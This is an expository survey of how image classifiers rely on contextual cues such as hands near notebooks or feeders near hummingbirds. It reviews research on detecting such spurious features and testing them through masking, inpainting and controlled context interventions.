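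Relevance is a difficult standard because someone has to decide what is relevant. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph, labelled "tench", of a person posing with a fish they have just caught. ImageNet has classes for "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not for "angler", so only the fish counts as relevant. If ImageNet had an "angler" class and the photograph were labelled that way, the person would be the target and the fish would be the context.

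If a model's use of context is judged by whether it resembles human judgement, some reliance on a nearby hand is acceptable, because people also use context. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that when an object appeared in an unexpected scene, models that process images and text together sometimes reported objects that would have suited the scene but were not there. A human-like model could use the hand to identify a blurred notebook, but should not report a notebook where there is only a hand.

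But human vision is an uncertain standard. Markov and Võ found that scenes mislead people too, so a model could copy human errors and still meet it. Bell and Wang add that most psychological studies recruit from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ elsewhere. Many developers also want their systems to do better than people, for instance at reading medical images.

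A correlation can be true and stable and still harm people. Bell and Wang give the example of a filter for abusive comments. Much online abuse mentions minority groups, so a filter that relies on such mentions will also block innocent comments that contain them. Similarly, if most hands in the training photographs had light skin, a classifier that relied on hands to recognise notebooks might do so less reliably when the hands were darker.

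### When the context alone triggers the label

*Spurious Features Everywhere*, which documented the hummingbird feeders, uses a narrower criterion for harm. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the class object but also appears without it. It is spurious if the classifier learns it as a feature of the class, and harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the class object is absent. The bird feeder meets all three conditions. Under this criterion, not every use of context is harmful, and harm can be tested directly with photographs that contain the feature but not the class object. The paper's dataset, Spurious ImageNet, consists of such photographs.

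Under this criterion, harm can take two forms. A classifier may assign a class to images that do not contain it, as when it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". It may also confuse two classes that share a feature. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier can favour whichever class has more training images with a jet. The feeder causes both kinds of error. A feeder is at least partly visible in about 30% of the hummingbird training images, and classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

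In the invented example, a hand alone gives 0.36 when the ratio is 5, so a program that answers yes or no would answer no. When the ratio is 30, the hand alone gives 0.77 and the program would answer yes. Under the criterion, the hand is harmless in the first case and harmful in the second, which seems right.

The result also depends on which answers are available. In a classifier with a thousand classes, 0.36 can easily be the highest score, so the same hand could lead it to answer "notebook" after all. A photograph of an empty feeder may show none of the thousand classes, but the classifier must still choose one. "Hummingbird" is then a reasonable guess, though the classifier shouldn't be highly confident in it. The bees are a clearer error because the right answer was available.

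The criterion is too lenient as a full definition of harm. In the café, a hand and a blurred menu together give 0.69 when the correct value is 0.31, although the hand alone would give only 0.36. The criterion also does not cover notebooks that the classifier misses because no hand is present. Someone who needs to find every notebook in a warehouse would care more about those misses than about false alarms.

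Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) adopt the same criterion in *Spawrious* but test for it differently. They generated about 152,000 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds and changed the pairings between training and testing. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data and 87% in another are in a jungle, while in the test images the corgis are in the jungle. To mislead the classifier, the background has to override a visible dog of another breed, which is a more demanding test of its influence than an image with no dog. But a classifier that gave the jungle exactly the weight the training data justified would also lose accuracy here. A low score therefore shows that the classifier depends on the background, but not whether that dependence was unreasonable given the training data.

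### The case for using context

Those who defend context point to images in which a model that looked only at the target object would have to guess. Tomaszewska and Biecek describe a room, empty except for one chair, that could be a doctor's room, a classroom or a theatre stage. A blackboard makes "classroom" by far the most likely. They also describe a silver hoop that could be a ring or a bracelet. The answer depends on its size, which nobody can judge without something else in the picture.

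They are mainly concerned with methods for explaining what a model does. Many of these produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the answer. A heatmap could highlight a person and a stethoscope in the same way whether the person was wearing it or being examined with it. Most of their examples also involve labels for places, roles or events, where the context is part of what the label means. Whether an object is a notebook doesn't depend on who is near it, so these examples give less direct support for using a hand as evidence. The silver hoop example is closer to the notebook case. A hand shows how large a pale rectangle is, which helps distinguish a notebook from a noticeboard.

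*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) defends using context to recognise ordinary objects. It argues that dismissing frequent pairings of object and background as "spurious correlations" ignores what the background contributes. It cites a study by Taesiri and colleagues, who trained separate classifiers on the objects and the backgrounds of a subset of ImageNet images. The background classifier correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

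This shows that the surroundings contain a lot of information that the object classifier did not have, but not that a single model can use it safely, because the model would also need to determine when to rely on the background over the object. The training and test images also came from the same dataset, so some of the information may be patterns created by the searches used to collect ImageNet, like the military uniforms that accompany spiked helmets.

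Janouskova and colleagues show that context can help or mislead a model, using two examples from CLIP, which is trained to match images with text. CLIP labelled a close crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the whole image "car" with 80% confidence. It identified an apple from a close crop with 99% confidence, but labelled it "tennis ball" with 89% confidence when the surroundings were included. They conclude that a model should be able to use context when it is informative and ignore it when it is misleading, and they propose a method that combines a prediction from the object with one from the whole image.

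### The case for recognising the object alone

The opposing argument starts from the idea that an object's label doesn't depend on its surroundings. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* puts it, a land bird does not become a water bird when it stands in front of water. Similarly, a notebook remains a notebook when the writer leaves the room. Gairola and colleagues criticise models for basing predictions on familiar neighbours instead of visual evidence from the target itself, which they call typicality bias.

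A classifier that relies only on the page also has a practical advantage, because its developer doesn't need to know how often hands will appear where people use it. Developers seldom know this, but users can add their own knowledge of the setting afterwards. If the classifier's score already reflects the hand, users may count the hand twice without realising. For example, a user who sees such a score of 0.69, notices the hand and multiplies the odds by 5 will arrive at 0.92.

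Ignoring context lowers accuracy when the object is unclear, as the calculation showed. It is also difficult to make existing models ignore context. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested ten backbones, the networks that turn images into features for other programs to use. For each of about 3,200 objects, they searched a database of roughly 845,000 objects for the one from a different image with the most similar features, and counted the result as correct if it belonged to the same category. They then repeated the search after painting everything outside the query object grey.

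When the context was removed, the networks kept between 28% and 67% of their original accuracy. The removal spoiled between 4 and 52 times as many searches as it corrected, depending on the network. For example, with only the object visible, a bench matched an aeroplane and a frisbee matched a cake. On average, the networks kept 20% of their accuracy for the smallest third of the objects and 80% for the largest third.

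These results are weaker evidence for the value of context than they first appear, because the grey area is itself an unusual context, while the objects in the database still had their natural surroundings. When a search failed, the query object's features had moved closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from both the missing information and the effect of the grey. The experiment does show that hiding the surroundings is not enough to make these networks rely on the object alone.

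Meivar and Avidan also see a disadvantage in relying on context. If an object's features include its surroundings, a search for it can return images with similar backgrounds and miss the same object in a new place. They trained a small additional network to keep the features steady as the context disappeared. On one dataset of specific objects, this improved searches that used the full image by 3.6 to 11.9 points on a standard measure of ranking quality. The networks had been relying on context too much, at least for that task.

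Going by the invented numbers, a program that ignores the hand loses almost no accuracy when the page is sharp, and it avoids errors if the ratio turns out to be different. When the page is blurred or covered, ignoring the hand lowers accuracy more, and using the hand is justified if someone has checked that hands and notebooks go together where the program will be used.

### Errors of both kinds on ImageNet

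*When does dough become a bagel?* gives a rough idea of how often context causes errors. A panel of five researchers reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on a subset of about 20,000 ImageNet validation images. They decided that 298 were correct or unclear answers, or reflected a problem with the original label, which left 378 mistakes. Of these, 78.3% were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. The panel attributed 13.8%, or about 52 mistakes, to spurious correlations. For a second, more accurate model, the share was 12.9%.

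This category includes both over-reliance on context and lack of context, so the 13.8% does not measure over-reliance alone. The model labelled one image "desktop computer" although it showed no computer, apparently because the scene contained the things that usually surround one.

For some of these mistakes, the panel looked up the ten training images that the model represented most similarly. A hammer that the model classified as a shovel was standing upright outdoors, and all ten of its nearest training images showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. For an image involving a dishwasher, eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. When a labelled object isn't visible, the model can learn the label only from context.

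Fifty-two mistakes are roughly 0.3% of the images, which suggests that context is a minor problem when objects appear in their usual company, as they mostly do in the validation images. The figure is little evidence about notebooks in a warehouse. The panel also assigned the categories by judging what probably went wrong, without changing the context to see whether the answer changed.

The panel sometimes needed context to decide whether the model was right. The model had labelled one yellow car a taxi, although its colour was the only obvious sign that it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched for pictures of taxis there. They found the same type of car with the same number plate design, and marked the answer correct.

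## Finding unlabelled objects that a model relies on

To calculate the hand's likelihood ratio, we need to know how many notebook images show a hand and how many other images do. A dataset labelled like ImageNet provides neither count, because its labels don't record whether a hand is present.

Someone who suspects that a model relies on hands can count the hands in a few hundred photographs. An object that nobody has thought of is harder to find. As Singla and Feizi note in *Salient ImageNet* (2021), most earlier methods began with people listing the features a model might rely on, so they could miss anything that wasn't on the list.

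Counting also shows only what is common in the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the possibly smaller set that the trained model uses. For example, hands, desks and mugs might all appear with notebooks, while the model uses only the hands. Examining the images can reveal all three, but finding out which ones the model uses requires examining the model as well.

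### Inspecting a network's features

Singla and Feizi started from a trained network and the ImageNet training images. The network they used, a ResNet-50, passes 2,048 features to its last layer. They chose a "robust" version, trained on images altered to mislead it, because the features of such networks often correspond to things people can recognise. They then scored each feature for each class:

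importance = average value of the feature × the feature's weight for the class

The average covers the training images that the network assigns to the class. A feature that responds to hands would score highly for "notebook" if it was usually active in those images and had a positive weight for "notebook" in the last layer.

Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-feature pairs. For each pair, five paid online workers looked at the five images that activated the feature most, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. In 160 pairs, most workers chose a separate object or the background, and Singla and Feizi call these features spurious. They found at least one in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features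 were spurious.

One of the 160 was fingers for the class "band aid", a case very similar to the hand and the notebook. To test the feature's influence, Singla and Feizi took the 65 "band aid" training images in which it was most active and added random noise to the region it highlighted. They gave these images to a standard ResNet-50, not the robust one in which they had found the feature. Its accuracy fell by 41.54 percentage points, so it got 27 fewer of the 65 images right.

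This figure measures how sensitive the standard network is to noise over the fingers, in images selected for a strong finger feature. It does not mean that the network would miss 41.54% of all plasters if there were no fingers. The noise was mild enough to leave the fingers recognisable. Plasters are often wrapped around fingers, so some of the noise probably fell on the plasters too. The test included no images of fingers without plasters, so it cannot show whether fingers alone would lead the network to predict "band aid".

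A comparison within the same class makes the result more convincing. Noise on another feature that workers judged spurious for "band aid" caused a drop of 43.1 points, while almost the same total amount of noise on a feature of the plaster caused a drop of 6.2. For some other classes, the total amounts of noise differed greatly, and matching them changed the result. At one noise setting, the house finch lost 24.6 points from noise on a spurious feature and 3.1 from noise on a feature of the bird, but the spurious region had received more noise in total. When Singla and Feizi raised the setting for the bird's feature until the totals matched, the loss from that feature was 60 points. Matching the totals also reversed the order for two other birds, the coucal and the jacamar.

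The method can miss a great deal, because people inspect only five of the 2,048 features per class. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, so a longer search would probably find more. Heatmaps also don't help with properties that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender. The figure of 160 out of 1,160 can't be generalized to ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi picked the classes on which networks were most and least accurate.

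### Tagging the images

Another approach is to tag what appears in each image and then pick out the tags that are irrelevant to the image's class. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) ran a tagging model on each training image, using a vocabulary of 4,585 words that covers objects, actions, colours and scenes. A photograph of someone writing might get the tags "notebook", "hand", "pen", "write" and "table". *MAVias* then gave the language model GPT-4o the class name and the tags, in batches of 100, and asked it to return only the tags relevant to the class. It treated the rest as possible sources of bias.

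The prompt defines a tag as relevant if it describes the object or an essential part of it, and lists "other objects" as irrelevant. For the class "bee", it gives "wing" as relevant and "flower" as irrelevant. "Hand" would therefore be irrelevant to "notebook" even if the two often appeared together. At this stage, GPT-4o sorts the tags by meaning, with no information about how often they occur or what a classifier does with them.

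To find irrelevant tags that affect a model, Sarridis and colleagues train an ordinary classifier and look for tags that go with higher accuracy. On ImageNet9, which groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes, the top ten tags for "instrument" included "hand", "play", "woman" and "table". People use their hands to play instruments, as they do to write in notebooks, so this case resembles the hand and the notebook. However, higher accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier uses hands, because photographs of someone playing a guitar may show the guitar larger or more clearly than photographs of a guitar in a shop.

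Errors can enter at both steps. The tagger cannot report an object that is missing from its vocabulary, which may include "hand" but no term for a writing grip. In a later stage, MAVias trains a classifier to stop using the irrelevant tags. This classifier's accuracy on its worst group of Waterbirds images was 93.7% with the full vocabulary but 78.1% with a tenth of it.

The language model also makes mistakes. Sarridis and colleagues checked its choices by hand on three datasets and found that 82% to 96% of the tags it returned as relevant were correct. But it left out 21% to 28% of the relevant tags, which then counted as irrelevant. For notebooks, such an omission could put "paper" on the list of things a classifier should ignore.

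*SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions instead of a fixed vocabulary. One model captions each image, and a language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the caption. The results form a table with a row for each image and a column for each item, where 1 means the item is in the caption and 0 means it isn't. These entries are pseudolabels, which are labels produced by a program instead of a person. SPELUNKA then tests whether a vision-language model associates the items with the object of interest. Captions can include things that no tag list contains, but they can also omit things that are visible. For example, the caption "a woman writing in a notebook" would put a 0 in the column for hands even if the image shows her hands.

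### Splitting a model's activity into concepts

A network's internal numbers are hard to label because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts these numbers into a much longer list, mostly zeros, in which each entry is meant to respond to only one thing, such as graffiti or a dog's lead.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, trained one on CLIP, which divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. Their autoencoder turns those into 32,768 numbers and then tries to recover the original 1,024. Training minimises:

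loss = reconstruction error + λ × total activity in the long list

The first term keeps the information, the second pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Training used about 1.28 million ImageNet images without their labels. Choi and Lim then discarded entries that were never strongly active or were active almost everywhere, which left 3,103. GPT-4o gave each remaining entry a short name, such as "writing", based on the five images that activated it most, with the parts that did not activate it blacked out.

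ConceptScope next sorts the concepts for each class into target, context and bias. It hides the part of the image where a concept is active, then shows only that part, and each time measures how well CLIP matches the image to the class name.

- necessity = match for the whole image ÷ match with the concept hidden
- sufficiency = match with only the concept visible ÷ match for the whole image
- alignment = (necessity + sufficiency) ÷ 2

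In Choi and Lim's example for ImageNet's "freight car" class, the whole image has a match of 0.25. Hiding the regions for "freight train" lowers it to 0.20, and showing only those regions raises it to 0.27. This gives a necessity of 1.25, a sufficiency of 1.08 and an alignment of about 1.17. Hiding the graffiti on the side of the car barely changes the match, and showing only the graffiti lowers it.

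A concept is a target if its alignment is above a cut-off, which is the mean for the class's concepts or a little higher, depending on the dataset. All other concepts are context. A context concept also counts as bias if its average activity in images of the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. By these rules, "freight train" is a target, while graffiti and railway tracks are context that appears often enough to count as bias.

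To apply the same rule to the hand, suppose, with invented numbers, that a notebook photograph has a match of 0.25, which is unchanged when the hand is hidden and falls to 0.18 when only the hand is visible. The hand's necessity is 1, its sufficiency is 0.72 and its alignment is 0.86. If the cut-off is 0.92, the hand is context. If context concepts in notebook images have an average activity of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the cut-off for bias is 0.05. A hand with an average activity of 0.08 would then count as bias, and one with 0.04 would not.

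This second cut-off compares hands with other things in notebook images, not with hands in images of other classes. If hands were equally common in every class, their presence would not be evidence that an image shows a notebook, but ConceptScope could still label them as bias. Discarding the entries that are active almost everywhere reduces this problem but could also remove hands from the analysis.

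ConceptScope did well on datasets with known biases. On NICO++, which pairs objects with misleading settings, 73% to 74% of the images it retrieved for a suspected bias showed the correct one, compared with 60% to 67% for the next best method. It also found unannotated pairings in ImageNet and a dataset of scenes, including necklaces with mannequins. Its main weaknesses come from CLIP. It cannot find a concept that CLIP doesn't represent, and CLIP's patches are too coarse to outline small objects well, so a hand resting on a page might share several patches with the page.

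### Common in the data or used by the model

ConceptScope describes a dataset. Its match scores come from CLIP and its activity scores come from the images, so the result for the hand would be the same for every classifier trained on those images, including one that ignored hands.

In a separate test, Choi and Lim measured how classifiers' accuracy varied with their concepts. They divided ImageNet's validation images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and ran 34 classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, and lowest when both were weak. We would expect this if the classifiers used context, but images of an object in an unusual place may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual viewing angle.

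*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) argues that dataset statistics cannot show which correlations a model has learned. Examining the model's errors is also not enough if the test images contain no exceptions to those correlations, such as notebooks without hands.

The BEE method examines the classifier's weights instead. It can compare phrases with these weights because CLIP represents images and words as lists of numbers in the same space. The weights for each class start as CLIP's representation of the class name, and training on labelled images then changes them. BEE collects phrases from automatic captions of the training images, removes those related to any class, and compares the rest with the trained weights. A phrase scores highly for a class if it is much closer to that class's weights than to those of the class it resembles least. If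 "hand" scored highly for "notebook", that would be evidence about the classifier itself, even if every notebook in the collection appeared with a hand.

One phrase BEE found for ImageNet's "fire truck" class was "firemen", which Păduraru and colleagues tested with generated images. A CLIP model trained further on ImageNet recognised all 1,000 generated peafowl. When the prompt also asked for firemen, it recognised 5.3% and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". Adding firemen probably also changed how the peafowl looked, so context doesn't explain the whole drop, but making peafowl harder to recognise would not by itself make the label "fire truck" especially likely.

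BEE is limited to a single layer of weights on top of a model that represents images and words together, and it can score only phrases from the captions. However, Păduraru and colleagues found that the same correlations affected other models, including ones in which they had retrained every layer.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside a vision transformer influence one another, and looks for concepts that the model relies on to recognize a class even though they rarely appear with that class in an unbiased environment. It reports examples for the freight car and the hummingbird. By this test, a model's reliance on hands to recognize notebooks would not count as spurious if hands often appear with notebooks in that environment. The result depends heavily on which collection of images is used to represent the unbiased environment.

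### Whether explanations reveal an unknown signal

Many people use explanation methods to look for unwanted reliance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heatmaps, concept scores and training-image rankings. Concept scores measure how much an answer depends on a concept that the user specifies, and training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced the answer.

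The researchers needed models whose reliance they knew in advance, so they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each signal appeared with only one class. They counted a model as reliant if adding the signal to images of other classes changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In the normal models they used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

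When the user knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, heatmaps usually highlighted it. None of the three methods clearly revealed the model's reliance when the user didn't know about the signal and examined images without it. Concept scores, for example, looked much the same for normal models and models that relied on the tag, unless the user tested for the tag itself. Likewise, testing a notebook classifier for "ruled lines" and "binding" would not reveal that it uses hands. The blurred background was hard to detect even for users who knew about it.

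Heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. For the simplest heatmap method and the dog photographs, models that relied on the tag averaged 0.71 and normal models, which ignored it, averaged 0.76, so the heatmaps highlighted the tag at least as clearly when the model ignored it.

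They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew which signals to look for. The table gives the median ratings for the reliant classifier. A useful explanation should lower these ratings.

| Explanation shown | Not told about the signals | Told about the signals |
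|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image rankings | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who knew about the signals and had concept scores rejected the classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals after all. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation directly. This addresses a weakness in the work of Adebayo and colleagues, who measured heatmaps by visual similarity and the other two methods with statistical tests. But even if an explanation contains information about a hidden signal, someone still has to recognise it, and the participants mostly did not.

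The hand is easier to notice than the hospital tag because most notebook photographs would contain one, so anyone looking through heatmaps would soon see some highlighted hands. But false alarms matter more here, because a highlighted hand could equally come from a classifier that ignores hands. Concept scores produced fewer false alarms but require the user to name the concept first. Lists like those from MAVias and ConceptScope can supply the names, so the two kinds of method are more useful together.

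### From a candidate to a judgement of harm

These methods all produce candidates that still need to be tested on the model. *S²COPE* (2026) gives an example from a collection of 29,967 skin images in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign growths. Its program produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" without being told about the patches. The researchers then inserted a patch into images of malignant growths that the classifier had identified correctly, and the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. This reliance is plainly harmful, since a patch beside a malignant growth does not make it benign.

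Fingers and plasters are a less obvious case. The workers who called fingers spurious were judging whether a finger is part of a plaster, and GPT-4o makes a similar judgement about tags. Their answers would be the same whether fingers were thirty times as common with plasters as without them or equally common. Knowing that the network uses fingers is also not enough to tell whether the reliance is harmful, since fingers can be good evidence when the plaster is hard to see. Finding out whether it is harmful requires testing the network on bare fingers and on plasters still in the box.

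## Testing the dependence by changing the context

The simplest test of whether a classifier depends harmfully on hands uses four photographs of the same desk: a notebook with a hand beside it, the notebook alone, the hand alone, and the empty desk. Removing the hand is a context intervention, a deliberate change to the context that leaves the target object unchanged. Some tests remove all the context to produce an object-only image, which shows just the target. The photograph of the hand alone is a context-only image, which keeps the surroundings but omits the target.

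### The four-image test

The tester records the "notebook" score for each photograph and makes two subtractions:

effect of the hand with a notebook = score for notebook and hand − score for notebook alone

effect of the hand without a notebook = score for hand alone − score for neither

The table gives the results for two invented models.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook and hand | 0.95 | 0.95 |
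| Notebook alone | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Hand alone | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Effect of the hand with a notebook** | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| **Effect of the hand without a notebook** | 0.22 | 0.77 |

Suppose each model answers "notebook" when its score is above 0.5, and an ordinary test set has 480 photographs with both objects, 480 with neither, 20 with only a notebook and 20 with only a hand. If every photograph gets the score in the table, Model A is right on all 1,000 and Model B on 960. Without the 40 photographs that show only one of the objects, the two models would have the same accuracy. In a warehouse where notebooks never appear with hands, Model A would identify every notebook and Model B would identify none.

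Both models respond to the hand, but only Model B's dependence on it is harmful. Model B misses a clearly visible notebook when there is no hand and reports a notebook when there is only a hand. Model A's response to the hand never changes its answer.

We can also compare these effects with how much a hand should count as evidence. Given the earlier likelihood ratios of 5 for a hand and 0.45 for no hand, bringing a hand into view should multiply the odds of a notebook by about 11. On the desk without a notebook, it multiplies Model A's odds by 10.8 and Model B's by 129. With the notebook there, it multiplies them by 2.1 and 28.5. Model A gives the hand about the right weight when there is no notebook and too little when there is one, which hardly matters because the page is clearly visible. Model B gives it far too much weight in both cases. This comparison treats the scores as probabilities,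 and many classifiers are too confident for that, so it is safer to start with the plain differences in score.

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) made the four-way comparison on a real classifier. They sorted COCO photographs by whether they showed a tennis racket, a person, both or neither. The classifier recognised 86.6% of the rackets that appeared with people and 41.2% of those that appeared without people. For photographs with no racket, accuracy was only 0.5 percentage points lower when people were present, although all the false alarms were in photographs with people. The dependence showed mainly as missed rackets, but COCO has so many photographs of people without rackets that half a percentage point can still mean a fair number of false alarms.

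In a separate test, Plumb and colleagues took photographs that showed both a person and a racket and covered the people. The classifier's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time. A racket photographed without a person may also be smaller or half inside a bag, which would lower accuracy whatever the classifier relied on. Covering the people keeps the racket the same but adds grey boxes to the picture, which might themselves affect the answer. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

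Plumb and colleagues also note that a developer can estimate accuracy elsewhere by weighting the accuracy on each of the four groups by how common that group will be. If a café camera's images are 10% notebooks with hands, 10% notebooks alone, 40% hands alone and 40% neither, Model A would still be right every time and Model B half the time. The estimate assumes that the notebooks and hands within each group look much the same in the café as they did in the test.

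### Conditions that sharpen the test

The four photographs do not rule out every explanation. A classifier might ignore a hand lying on an empty desk because the picture is odd, but still respond to a hand that is holding something. One extra photograph should therefore show a hand holding a clearly visible cup or paperback, and another should show a hand pressing a pen against the bare desk. If only the photograph with the pen raises the score, the model has learned to respond to the act of writing and not to hands in general.

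Another useful photograph keeps the hand in view and adds something unusual beside the notebook, such as a toaster. Model B's low score for the notebook alone could mean that the model relies on the hand, or that it does badly in any unfamiliar setting. The new photograph helps to separate these explanations, because a fall in the score would come from the toaster rather than from a missing hand. Neighbouring objects can lower a label's score as well as raise it. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to treat a cat as a sign that there is no tie.

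The most informative change is to shrink or blur the notebook, once with the hand in the image and once without. Given the earlier frequencies, the hand should raise a sharp notebook's score by only 0.02, from 0.98 to almost 1.00, but a blurred notebook's score by 0.52, from 0.17 to 0.69. A large effect on a blurred notebook is therefore not evidence of a harmful dependence.

| Photograph | Score if the hand is sound evidence | Score if the dependence is harmful |
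|---|---|---|
| Clear notebook, no hand | High | Low |
| Hand on an empty desk | Low | High |
| Hand holding a clearly visible cup | Low | High |
| Hand and clear notebook beside a toaster | High | High, unless toasters count against notebooks |
| Blurred notebook with a hand | Fairly high | High |
| Blurred notebook, no hand | Low or uncertain | Low |

Blurred photographs alone barely distinguish useful context from dangerous dependence. As the notebook becomes clearer, the effect of the hand should shrink almost to nothing if the model is using it as useful context, but stay large if the dependence is dangerous.

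*Concept Regions Matter* includes a version of the smaller-notebook condition in its tests of CLIP on edited ImageNet photographs from 33 classes. In some of the photographs, an image generator extended the scenery around the object so that the object filled less of the frame. This edit lowered accuracy by about 25% or more in every class, whereas flips, crops and rotations lowered it in some classes and barely affected others. CLIP recognised one African elephant at its original size but classified a smaller version on a railway track as a freight car. Small elephants are harder to recognise anywhere, so the lower accuracy alone doesn't show dependence on context. The misclassification is stronger evidence of that dependence, because a small elephant doesn't look like a freight car.

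### Masking

A tester who has only existing photographs has to remove the hand from them. The easiest way is to paint over it in black or grey, but the painted area may itself affect the model's output.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50 classified them. When half of a photograph was blacked out, the model's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, which a picture covered in black squares resembles. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first. A tester who blacked out a hand and saw the "notebook" score fall could easily attribute the fall to the missing hand when the black shape had caused it.

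Removing an object is cleaner with a vision transformer. It splits the image into patches and processes each as a separate item, so the tester can leave out the ones that contain the hand without filling the gap. When Jain and colleagues tested a transformer this way, it mostly kept its original answer or switched to a related one. A ResNet needs a complete grid of pixels, so the tester has to fill the gap with something. Retraining the ResNet on images with missing patches reduces the effect of the filler, but the results then apply to the retrained network, not the one the developer wanted to use.

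According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), the bias also varies with the share of the image removed, and correcting a model's outputs separately for different shares reduces it. Without such a correction, a large hand could seem more influential than a small one just because painting over it removes more of the image.

Masking works even less well for context-only images. *Spurious Features Everywhere* points out that painting over an object exactly along its outline leaves its shape visible, while covering it with a box can hide much of the scene. Notebooks are an extreme case because a black rectangle under a writing hand looks a lot like a black notebook.

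### Removing objects by inpainting

Inpainting replaces the hand with invented background instead of a flat colour. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, were early users of it for this purpose. They trained a classifier on COCO and then removed objects from the test photographs one at a time. A photograph of a keyboard and a monitor gave one version without the keyboard and one without the monitor. They required the following of the "keyboard" score:

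score with the keyboard present and a neighbour removed ≥ score with the keyboard removed

In the notebook example, the test compares a model's "notebook" score for an image of the notebook alone with its score for an image of the hand alone. The model passes if the first score is higher. Model A passes, with 0.90 for the notebook and 0.25 for the hand, and Model B fails, with 0.40 and 0.80. This requirement is weak, because a model that scored 0.85 and 0.80 would pass and still detect a notebook when only the hand was there.

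Shetty and colleagues removed neighbouring objects from images one at a time. The classifier failed in 34% of cases when they took the lowest score across the edited versions, and in 24% when they took the average. In one photograph, the raw "keyboard" score was higher with the keyboard removed (4.67) than with the monitors removed (1.99). Such failures were hard to predict from ordinary tests. The "mouse" class had an average precision of 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but failed in more than 90% of cases.

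Shetty and colleagues also tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Removing a car noticeably changed the network's outline of the road in 21% of the photographs that had both, and its outline of the pavement in 22%. They argue that errors in the inpainting could not explain the results, because most removals left most other classes unaffected, while bad inpainting would have affected them all. Unedited photographs support this, as the overlap between the road the network marked and the real one was 0.86 in scenes with cars and 0.68 in scenes without. Some effects were not faults. For example, removing a plant affected the labelling of the pot half the time, often because an empty pot looks like a bin.

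Inpainting has improved a great deal since then. *What Do They See?* (2026), which removes objects from driving scenes to test the models that steer cars, argues for photorealistic inpainting over blackouts and blurring. An edited picture that stays close to those the model normally sees makes it more likely that a changed output is a response to the missing object. The assumption is that the edit removed the object and did nothing else, and this often fails:

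- *OmniEraser* (2025) reports that inpainting methods struggle with shadows and reflections, and easily fill the gap with an unwanted object of about the same shape.
- *OSOR* (2026) compares newer methods and still finds some that invent content in the gap and some that leave shadows behind.
- In *GeoRemover* (2025), an outline that covered only part of a bottle led the program to complete the bottle instead of removing it.

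A careless outline around a hand could produce a second hand in the same way, and a shadow of fingers on the page might be enough to keep the score high.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, show how to check for errors in edited images. They used a current image editor, Nano Banana 2, to make 1,306 edited versions of 307 photographs, and compared how people and 19 vision-language models described them. Two people checked that the object was gone from each edited picture, but when the editor removed a television, it also removed a pink glow from the wall around it.

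Wen and colleagues measured how much each picture had changed outside the edited area and found that this change was only weakly related to the size of the removed object. They also repeated all the edits with an older program of a different type. Their main result, that the models' descriptions depend more on large objects than people's do, held with both programs. Two programs can still fill gaps in the same way, for instance by putting paper under a writing hand, so someone should check what each edit added as well as what it removed.

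Wen and colleagues excluded objects that covered more than 30% of the image, as Shetty and colleagues had, because programs are bad at filling in that much of a scene. A close-up of a hand and forearm could well exceed that limit.

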